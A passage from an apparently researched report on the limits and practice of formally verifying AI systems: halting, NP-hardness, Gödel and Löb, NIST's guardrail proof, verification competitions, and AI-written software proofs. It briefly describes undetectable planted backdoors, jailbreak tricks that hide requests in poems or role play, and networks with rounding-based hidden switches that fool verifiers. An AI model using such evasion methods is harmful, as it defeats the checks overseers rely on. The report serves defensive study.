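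AI can also help determine whether particular programs stop. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested language models on C programs from a verification competition. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about as well as the leading verification tools at this task. However, the models often failed to supply formal evidence for their correct answers. This matters for external verification because an outside checker has no reason to trust an answer without such evidence.

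A time limit makes every rule in the table decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up, but the decision may still be slow. Any method that finishes well before the time limit will be wrong about some program, because a program could run the method on itself and then do the opposite of what the method predicts. Pérez-Acle proves that any method that is always right must, for some programs, take roughly as long as running them. Real computers are finite, so questions about them are decidable in principle, but a machine with only 300 bits of memory already has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

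### Networks and the agents built from them

A single pass through a neural network involves a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, then stops. If the input has a maximum length, there are finitely many inputs, so a verifier could in principle try them all, but in practice there are far too many. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) can receive about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

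A limit on input length can determine whether a general verification method exists. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in a version that classifies text instead of writing it. They asked whether any input makes the network answer "yes". For the payment agent, this could mean asking whether the network would approve any invoice that breaks the company's rules. They proved that no method can answer the question for every such network if inputs can be of any length and the network calculates with unlimited precision. Such a method exists if inputs have a maximum length, or if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real networks do.

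The general problem applies again to agents, because an agent uses a network repeatedly and stores information between uses. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with limited precision cannot carry out some computations on inputs of unlimited length, such as arithmetic on arbitrarily long expressions, even if it writes out its reasoning. They then add a memory, a loop and a few simple tools. In each round, one transformer determines whether to stop, another works out the next step, and a tool writes the result to memory. They show how to build an agent of this kind that computes the same thing as any given computer program.

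So no method can decide, for every agent with unlimited memory, whether it will ever send a forbidden payment. Real agents have limited memory, but usually far more than 300 bits, so checking every state is impossible in practice. Some proofs are still possible, such as the one about the payment gate, which holds however powerful the agent is.

### How hard it is to verify a network

Even questions that a verifier can always answer in principle may take too long. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It argues that determining whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range, such as a dangerous instruction to an aircraft, is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but a fast method for every case would also give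 fast methods for many other problems that have resisted decades of effort.

The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the aim is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, add up the values of its three parts and feed the total, s, into a small piece of network that computes

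y = 1 − max(0, 1 − s)

If A and B are false and C is true, then s is 0 and so is y. If at least one part is true, s is 1 or more and y is exactly 1. The network then adds up the y values. With 50 clauses, the total can reach 50 only if every clause holds. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the total can reach 50 could therefore quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution. (Katz and colleagues use extra units to force each input close to 0 or 1.)

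Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof. Katz and colleagues had assumed that a bad input is always quick to check, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead specify which ReLUs are on and which are off, which leaves a system of linear inequalities that computers can solve quickly. They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer. The difficulty comes from the number of on-off combinations, which for 300 ReLUs is 2³⁰⁰, the same as the number of states of the 300-bit machine.

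This means that no method can be fast for every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Fast proofs about particular networks are still possible, and practical solvers can often discard most of the combinations. A proof of safety has to account for every input, whereas one bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe. If NP differs from coNP, as most experts believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

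For transformers the problem can be harder still. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the question they study is NEXPTIME-hard for a broad class of transformers that store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Standard results in complexity theory then imply, without relying on unproved assumptions, that some true safety claims about these networks have no proof that is both short and quick to check. Even an honest developer with unlimited computing power could therefore not always give an outside inspector such a proof.

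A dishonest developer could also create hard cases deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some flaws that no efficient inspection of the model can find. A tool that works well on honestly trained networks may therefore miss a planted flaw.

### Whether a proof system can vouch for itself

External verification relies on a formal system, a set of axioms and rules from which people or machines construct proofs. It would be reassuring to have a proof within the system that everything it proves is true. But in 1931, Kurt Gödel published two theorems that exclude this for any useful system. As the encyclopedia entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Nor can such a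 system prove its own consistency, that is, prove that it never leads to a contradiction. (The theorems apply to systems whose axioms a computer can list.)

Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved it, the system would have proved something false, which can be shown to lead to a contradiction. So a consistent system can't prove the statement, which makes the statement true. The system can itself prove that if it is consistent, the statement is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove the statement. So a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) presents proofs of both incompleteness theorems, checked in Lean.

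Löb's theorem gives a more precise limit on what a system can prove about its own reliability. Suppose a system can prove "if the system proves S, then S is true" for some statement S. Löb showed that the system can then prove S. To see why, add "S is false" to the axioms. The enlarged system can now prove that the original system doesn't prove S, which is the same as proving that adding "S is false" causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. This means that S follows from the original axioms. Now let S be "0 = 1". A system that could prove "if the system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. Therefore, no consistent system can prove its own soundness.

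LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an AI that designs its own successors and wants to prove that any conclusion they reach will be true. If they share its axioms, Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. The AI could still prove something narrower, such as that a successor's payments will never exceed a limit.

An external checker has an easier job, because it checks the steps of a proof without having to justify the axioms. People who rely on the result still have to trust those axioms. They could ask for a proof in a stronger system that the axioms are consistent, but then they would have to trust that system. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) notes that most consistency proofs more or less assume what they set out to prove, and that Gödel's theorems are irrelevant to whether a proof assistant's code correctly implements its logic.

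People can investigate both questions without relying on a system to prove its own reliability. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that Lean's logic and an extended form of standard set theory have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean's axioms could therefore lead to "0 = 1" only if that set theory did too. As for the code, Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a second checker for Lean, used it to check Lean's entire mathematical library, and began to prove properties of the kernel. Both efforts still require trust in some axioms.

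### The proof that NIST announced

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails can block every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI from answering dangerous requests, and an adversarial prompt is one written to make the AI break its rules. The proof had appeared in May in *IEEE Security & Privacy* as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026).

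The proof depends on a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The complexity of a string of characters is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly require a program not much shorter than the digits themselves. Chaitin showed that every sound formal system has a complexity limit, and that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds that limit.

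Suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity of more than a billion bits, meaning that no program of a billion bits or fewer outputs it. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and output the string. The program would have to contain the system's rules and the number one billion, which takes about 30 bits to write. If the rules take up a few thousand bits, the whole program is far shorter than a billion bits, yet it outputs the string, which contradicts the proof. So the system cannot have such a proof.

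In Vassilev's 2025 preprint, a policy blocks an infinite set of prompts, and a checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The main theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement it can never accept. The proof uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is one of the blocked prompts. The result is Chaitin's theorem restricted to blocked prompts.

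Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A finite filter that rejects every prompt is useless, but no prompt can evade it. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the complexity of x, not whether the policy blocks x, and every x in the proof is a prompt that the policy does block. Suppose a filter of a few lines of code rejects every prompt, of any length, that contains the word "bomb". As the theorem requires, some of those prompts will be so complex that nobody can prove how complex they are, but the filter will still reject them.

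Vassilev gives a second, even weaker version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Such a system has only finitely many possible prompts, and one of them is the most complex, so the statement about x is false for every prompt once n is large enough. Vassilev then counts it as an example of the limit that the checker does not accept a false statement.

NIST takes the result to mean that developers can't secure an AI once and then leave it alone. It recommends that red teams constantly look for new attacks, developers update the guardrails against each one found, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev also points out that the proof doesn't include a method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders have a chance to find weaknesses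 first.

This is good advice, but the best support for it comes from elsewhere in the preprint. Vassilev notes that "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a request for history, for an academic discussion or for instructions, and a filter may be unable to tell which. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem, a role play or a picture made of letters. The filter for "bomb" fails similarly, because someone can describe a bomb without using the word. These are all failures to specify which requests are harmful, and they justify continual monitoring without a theorem about complexity. They don't show that every guardrail must fail, and the payment gate is a counterexample to that claim.

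### Hasan's theorem and its corollary

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and states the theorem more carefully. Hasan combines an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow into one string, x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the complexity of the string. For any sound formal system that can express these ideas and whose proofs a computer can list, Hasan proves that once n is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

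P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is again Chaitin's. If the system could prove such a statement for a large n, a short program could search for the proof and output x, so x would be less complex than stated.

The theorem is correct, but Hasan draws a much stronger corollary from it, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case whose complexity exceeds a given bound. The paper offers no separate proof of this, and as a general claim it is false. For example, a policy might require the output to be at most 10. If the input is a billion random measurements and the output is 7, the case x is extremely complex, but a verifier only has to read the output and confirm that 7 is at most 10. It can do the same for every compliant x, however complex the input is, and any formal system strong enough for the theorem can express this calculation as a proof.

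The theorem still holds in this example, because the system can prove the first half of the joint statement, P(x), but can't prove that x is complex enough to satisfy the second half, K(x) > n. The corollary treats a failure to prove both halves together as a failure to prove the first. The example is also consistent with Hasan's assumption that a substantial share of all possible strings comply with the policy. With a simple encoding, many strings comply because the input can be anything while the output stays at 7.

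The corollary's conclusion does hold for some policies. If the output is a program and the policy is that it must never perform a forbidden action, Pérez-Acle's results show that every sound verifier fails to certify infinitely many compliant programs. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given bound, so some of these programs must lie above it. But the verifier fails because of the halting problem, which applies to simple programs as well as complex ones.

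Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, as programs do in Necula and Lee's scheme. However, the software that checks those proofs is itself a fixed verifier. If its formal system contained no proof that an output complied, the AI could not attach one. The recommendation works for policies such as "at most 10", where the proof exists and the corollary is wrong.

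## Experiments on verifying neural networks

No method can quickly verify every neural network unless P = NP, but researchers have proved useful properties of many particular networks. Their tools calculate limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a given range.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Suppose two sensors each give a reading between 0 and 1, and a small network calculates how far apart the readings are. It has two ReLUs, the units that turn negative inputs into zero:

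h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The claim to prove is that y is at most 1, whatever the readings.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and upper bound on the value of each part of the network, from input to output. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated and allows both to be 1 at once, when at least one of them is always zero.

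Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is zero and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every pair of readings, so the claim is true.

A verifier only has to split on undecided ReLUs, the ones whose input could be either positive or negative. But n undecided ReLUs can require 2ⁿ cases, or about a trillion when n is 40.

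Tight bounds reduce the number of splits, but interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of a verifier's tighter bounds with interval bounds to save memory. The bounds on the output moved by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. They were still correct, but bounds that loose are rarely enough to prove anything.

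### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each part of the network depends on the input. Write z for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. On that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, and ReLU(−z) never rises above (−z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The z terms cancel, so this proves the claim without splitting. A method called CROWN does the same for large networks by working backwards from the output to bound it with linear functions of the input.

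Other claims still need splitting. Suppose a second network calculates

w = ReLU(z) − 2 × ReLU(z − 0.5)

The highest value w can reach is 0.5, when z is 0.5. To limit w from above, a verifier needs an upper line for the first ReLU and a lower line for the second, because the network subtracts it. ReLU(v) is never below λv for any slope λ between 0 and 1, so

w ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 2λ(z − 0.5)

With a slope of 0, this only shows that w is at most 1. A slope of 0.25 lowers the limit to 0.75, and no other slope does better. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes automatically.

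To prove that w never exceeds 0.6, the verifier has to split on the sign of z. When z is negative, both ReLUs output zero, so w is zero. When z is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs exactly z, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives w ≤ z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5, which is below 0.6.

In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier calculates a bound, splits the problem into cases if the bound is too weak, and repeats this for each case until it has a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Another extension, β-CROWN, includes the conditions for each case when calculating the bounds, which lets a graphics processor (GPU) handle thousands of cases at once. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods.

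Memory is often the practical limit on verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a network's weights over two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. But during branch and bound, the slopes for individual units took up more memory than the weights.

### Randomized smoothing

When a network is too large for these methods, a statistical guarantee may still be available. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in a 2019 paper, a network classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common answer is the output. A small change to the image barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so an answer with a large majority must remain the most common.

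If a fraction p of all possible noisy copies gives the winning answer, and p is more than half, then the answer can't change for any image within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and p is 99%, R is about 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. This distance combines the changes to all the pixels, so a change of this size spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical test image alters each value by less than one of its 255 steps of brightness.

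Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample of perhaps 100,000 noisy copies of the input. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong. An outside inspector would need to generate the noise, because a developer could repeat the sampling until it gave a favourable result. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so the finished product has to run the network many times for every answer.

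In 2019 the method scaled to networks with tens of millions of parameters, far more than exact verifiers could handle. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against any change to the image within a distance of 0.5.

### Results from the 2026 competition

The best-known test of exact verifiers uses experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. One of the rules that the system's engineers wrote is that the network must not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). In the original experiments, verifying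 a rule took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools can now settle all 186 of the ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. The competition ran 13 tools on rented machines, most of them with a single GPU. Its main track had 3,373 questions, each about whether a network has a stated property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

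The following table shows some of the winner's results.

| Network and property | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice follows the engineers' rules | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier gives the right label throughout a region containing paraphrases | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predicted power-grid settings stay close to physical limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes on average | 62 | 6 | 1 |
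| Classifier of small photographs withstands slight changes to the pixels | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier from 2014, withstands slight changes to some or all pixels | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifier withstands slight changes to the pixels | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers withstand slight changes to the pixels | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

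The overall figure of 94% somewhat overstates the tools' strength, because nearly a third of the questions concerned the tiny sentence classifier. The winner settled 91% of the rest. The settled questions also include many in which the network failed.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about VGG-16 but only 62% of those about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The number of units that remain undecided matters more, and it depends on the range of inputs, the type of network and how its developers trained it.

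Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for some of the best such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that ordinary networks classify with over 95% accuracy. One network classified 84% of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66% would keep their correct label if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57% correctly, and 35% would provably keep their correct label under changes of that size.

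These proofs also cover much less than the payment gate's proof, which holds for all sequences of proposals. Each image proof covers only a small region around one photograph, so a new photograph needs a new proof. Each ACAS Xu rule covers a range of flight situations, so its scope is closer to that of the gate's proof.

### Whether to believe the verifier

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample, including the winner, which received one. Some of these errors were harmless, such as invalid counterexamples, which anyone can detect by running the network on them. A tool called Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a late bug made it write out invalid counterexamples.

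A false claim that a property holds is more dangerous than a false claim that it fails, and harder to detect. The competition accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, 77 more than the winner. Those results may be right, but ACT gave incorrect results on 10 questions elsewhere. The people who set the transformer questions had also removed those for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" without checking anything would probably have got the same score.

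Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs with such claims. For the network that calculates w, a proof could list the two cases and the slope of 0.5, and a short program could redo the arithmetic. An outside inspector wouldn't have to trust the verifier, just as the user of a proof assistant doesn't have to trust whoever found the proof. But the list could be very long for a network that needed millions of cases.

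AI makes this more pressing. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months by directing Anthropic's Claude Code, which did most of the work. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions and received no penalties. Many more people will be able to produce a capable verifier this way, but few of them will be able to inspect all its code.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to verify because of a calculation called softmax. A transformer's attention heads compute scores for how much each part of the input should influence another, and softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Raising one score therefore lowers all the other weights, and bounds that ignore this connection are loose.

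*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a quick way to calculate one of the bounds exactly. The problem is like that of a teacher who wants to make a student's weighted average as low as possible and can vary each exam's weight within limits. The teacher should give marks below some dividing line the most weight allowed and marks above it the least. With 16 exams, there are only 17 places to put the line, so the teacher can check them all. A verifier can do the same with attention scores.

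They tested the method on small networks that tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. When each pixel could change by up to 3% of the full brightness range, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20% to 78%. For networks that distinguish all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also tightened the bounds for transformers and verified many cases that earlier methods could not. Its advantage was greater in deeper networks.

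Researchers have begun to verify language models, mostly for narrower properties. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for certifying that replacing words with synonyms does not change a model's classification of a text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attention head in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, would keep focusing on the same word if the numbers representing the input changed slightly.

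Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that seemed to do the same job, detecting repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences. For the smallest range of changes, they could certify that one head's focus was stable on all 60 sentences, but could certify the other's on only one. The difference is large enough to suggest that the two heads behave differently, although the failure to certify the second head does not prove that it is unstable.

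The certified ranges are very small. By the researchers' own calibration, a typical range extends only 3–7% of the way to the nearest input with a different token. No other sentence lies within it, so the guarantee covers slight numerical changes to one sentence but does not cover other text a user might type. For results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues also estimated one source of error by sampling and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor, so these results are weaker than full proofs.

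The experiments also included a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. The method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attempts to find violations suggested that up to 91% might be certifiable.

Leading models are far larger. Most companies no longer publish the size of their best models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total, according to DeepSeek's technical report. That is nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 9 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) also complain that the networks researchers verify do not resemble the ones people use. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* and name large models and the lack of real-world validation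 as persistent gaps.

Text generation would pose a further difficulty even for a verifier that could handle a network of this size. An image classifier runs once and gives one of a fixed number of labels, but a language model runs again for each token it writes, and each token becomes part of the next input. A proof about a long answer would therefore have to cover all the ways the text could develop.

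### Proofs built from an understanding of the network

The methods so far follow a network's arithmetic without using any knowledge of what the network is doing. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, might allow much shorter proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. The goal was to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible lists.

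The obvious proof is to run the transformer on every list. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each additional number multiplies the work by 64. But if researchers discover that the transformer pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output, they can check those two steps separately. They check that larger numbers attract more attention than smaller ones, which involves only 4,096 pairs, and that the copying works. The rest of the proof puts a limit on how much the other parts of the network could interfere.

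The shorter proof usually gives a weaker result. Running the transformer on every list gives its exact accuracy, while the shorter proof relies on worst-case assumptions about whatever it doesn't cover. It might therefore prove only that accuracy is at least 80%, even for a transformer that is almost always right. Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful understanding of the transformer gave a tighter bound, and suggested using the bound to judge how faithful an understanding is.

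*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program uses the network's weights and a proposed explanation to calculate a worst-case limit on performance. A wrong explanation makes the limit less useful but doesn't make it false. This suits external verification well, because an inspector could use an explanation from the developer or an AI without trusting it.

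The main obstacle is that small unexplained effects add up. Suppose the correct answer leads the next best by 5 points, and 100 minor effects could each raise or lower that lead by 0.1 points. If the effects are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and shift the lead by about 1 point. Without an explanation for them, a proof has to allow for all 100 pushing the same way, which would shift the lead by 10 points and could overturn the answer. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees, but such estimates would not rule out the rare inputs that an attacker looks for.

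Later work has stayed with small networks or narrow tasks. In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned an operation from abstract algebra. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input and established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns explanations of parts of a transformer into claims that an automated solver can check, but only for a particular task with a finite set of inputs. A threefold speedup would help little with a language model, which has more possible prompts than anyone could ever try. An understanding of the network would be useful there only if it shortened the proof by an astronomical factor and left very little unexplained.

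### Proofs that fail when the computer rounds

Most of these proofs describe a network that calculates with exact numbers. Real computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the rest. As a result, the order of a calculation can affect the answer. Consider the sum

100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

The exact value of 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 is 1. In the common 32-bit format, numbers of this size are 8 apart, so a computer that adds from left to right rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000 and gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1.

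Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to defeat two verifiers. Their efficient search found inputs that made the network, when run, violate a guarantee the verifier had certified.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can keep track of its own rounding and still be wrong about the deployed network, which may round differently. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. In a simplified version, a network could contain the sum above as a hidden switch, and behave safely when the result is 1 but dangerously when it is 0. A verifier that did the subtraction first would get exactly 1 and certify the network, which would then misbehave on a machine that added from left to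 right. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

Rounding errors in an honestly trained network are usually tiny, and a small safety margin will often cover them. A margin does not help against the hidden switch, which turns a rounding error into a large change in behaviour, so the problem matters most when the inspector does not trust the developer. External verification is meant for that situation. The inspector could require the network to run with fixed precision and a fixed order of operations, and verify exactly that version. But GPUs often change the order from one run to the next to save time, and Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for real deployments are significantly harder to compute.

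The 2026 competition also changed its rules to deal with rounding. Previous competitions had accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other disproved it. The new rules require the input to lie exactly within the permitted range and specify which software checks the output. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the software.

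The file formats can also leave it unclear what a proof covers. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard format for exchanging networks describes convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in a single sentence with no mathematical definition. The competition's language for writing properties had no formal definition until a new version appeared in 2026.

### Stability, honesty and harmlessness

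Most of the properties in these experiments concern stability, meaning that a small change to the input should not change the output much. Researchers favour stability partly because it is easy to write down. Cordeiro and colleagues give the standard definition, in which f is the network, x̂ is a chosen input, and ε and δ are small numbers:

for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

In words, if x is within ε of x̂, the two outputs are within δ of each other. The formula doesn't depend on what the input means or whether the output is right, so a chatbot that gave the same false answer to every version of a question would satisfy it.

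Engineers can write more meaningful rules when a network's inputs and outputs are physical quantities. In ACAS Xu, "directly ahead and approaching" corresponds to a range of angles and speeds, and "clear of conflict" is one of five possible outputs. Rules for a power grid can refer to voltages and currents. A language model's inputs and outputs are tokens, and no known formula identifies the dishonest or harmful sequences. Whether chemical instructions are dangerous may depend on the conversation. A definition of lying would also have to specify what the model believes, and nobody knows how to read that reliably from its weights. Dolcetti and colleagues note more generally that properties of generative models are harder to identify and formalise than those of classifiers.

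A developer could train a second network to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and then try to prove that the language model never produces an answer classified as harmful. Even with such a proof, the model could still produce harmful answers that the second network misclassifies as harmless.

The competition's sentence classifier shows how far present methods are from verifying that an AI system is honest. One version detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because some laws require chatbots to disclose this. Its designers used a language model and other tools to produce variations of each question, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. Some points in the box correspond to no real sentence, and a new wording of the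 question may fall outside it. Even a proof that covered every wording would show only that the classifier detects the question, and the chatbot could still answer that it is human.

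## Proofs about the software that AI runs on and writes

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot is honest, but every chatbot depends on ordinary software. An operating system controls which files it can open, other programs decode the documents that users upload, and a program like the payment gate may determine which of its actions take effect. Programmers can often state exactly what such software should do. For a long time, cost was the main obstacle to proving that the software does it.

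### What a proof used to cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps the programs running on it apart. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, put the work at about two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, with 200,000 lines of proof. That is one person-year of verification for every 435 lines of code. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years.

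Language models suit this work because they can try again whenever the checker rejects a proof, as Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025). Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's then-new coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. By October 2026, agents were writing proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long.

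### From crash tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a study with Theorem, a verification company. Their system, OSS-Verify, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (ready-made code that other programs use). Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, who took no part in the study, describe the method in detail.

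It starts from fuzzing, which tests a program by automatically feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. Each project supplies a fuzz harness, a short function that receives some bytes and passes them to the library being tested. A harness for a library that reads data files might pass the bytes to the reader, then release the memory it used.

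A fuzzer can try only some of the possible inputs. OSS-Verify turns the same harness into a theorem about all of them, up to a limit:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally

Software uses the compiled program to generate the exact statement to be proved. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

The theorem rules out more than obvious crashes. OSS-Verify compiles the libraries with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program when it uses memory it shouldn't, so an error that might otherwise pass unnoticed becomes a crash. Some harnesses also check results. For example, a harness can compress some data, decompress it, and crash if the two versions differ. A proof that this harness never crashes also proves that the data is unchanged after compression and decompression.

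Anthropic and Theorem obtained proofs for 239 harnesses. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. At the pace of the seL4 team, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. The AI's proofs are probably much longer than an expert's would be, so this comparison overstates the work saved, but even a tenth of that time would not have been feasible.

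The trusted base is much smaller. It consists of the harness, the theorem, the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux, the Rocq checker, and the computer that runs it.

### Why the proofs concern machine code

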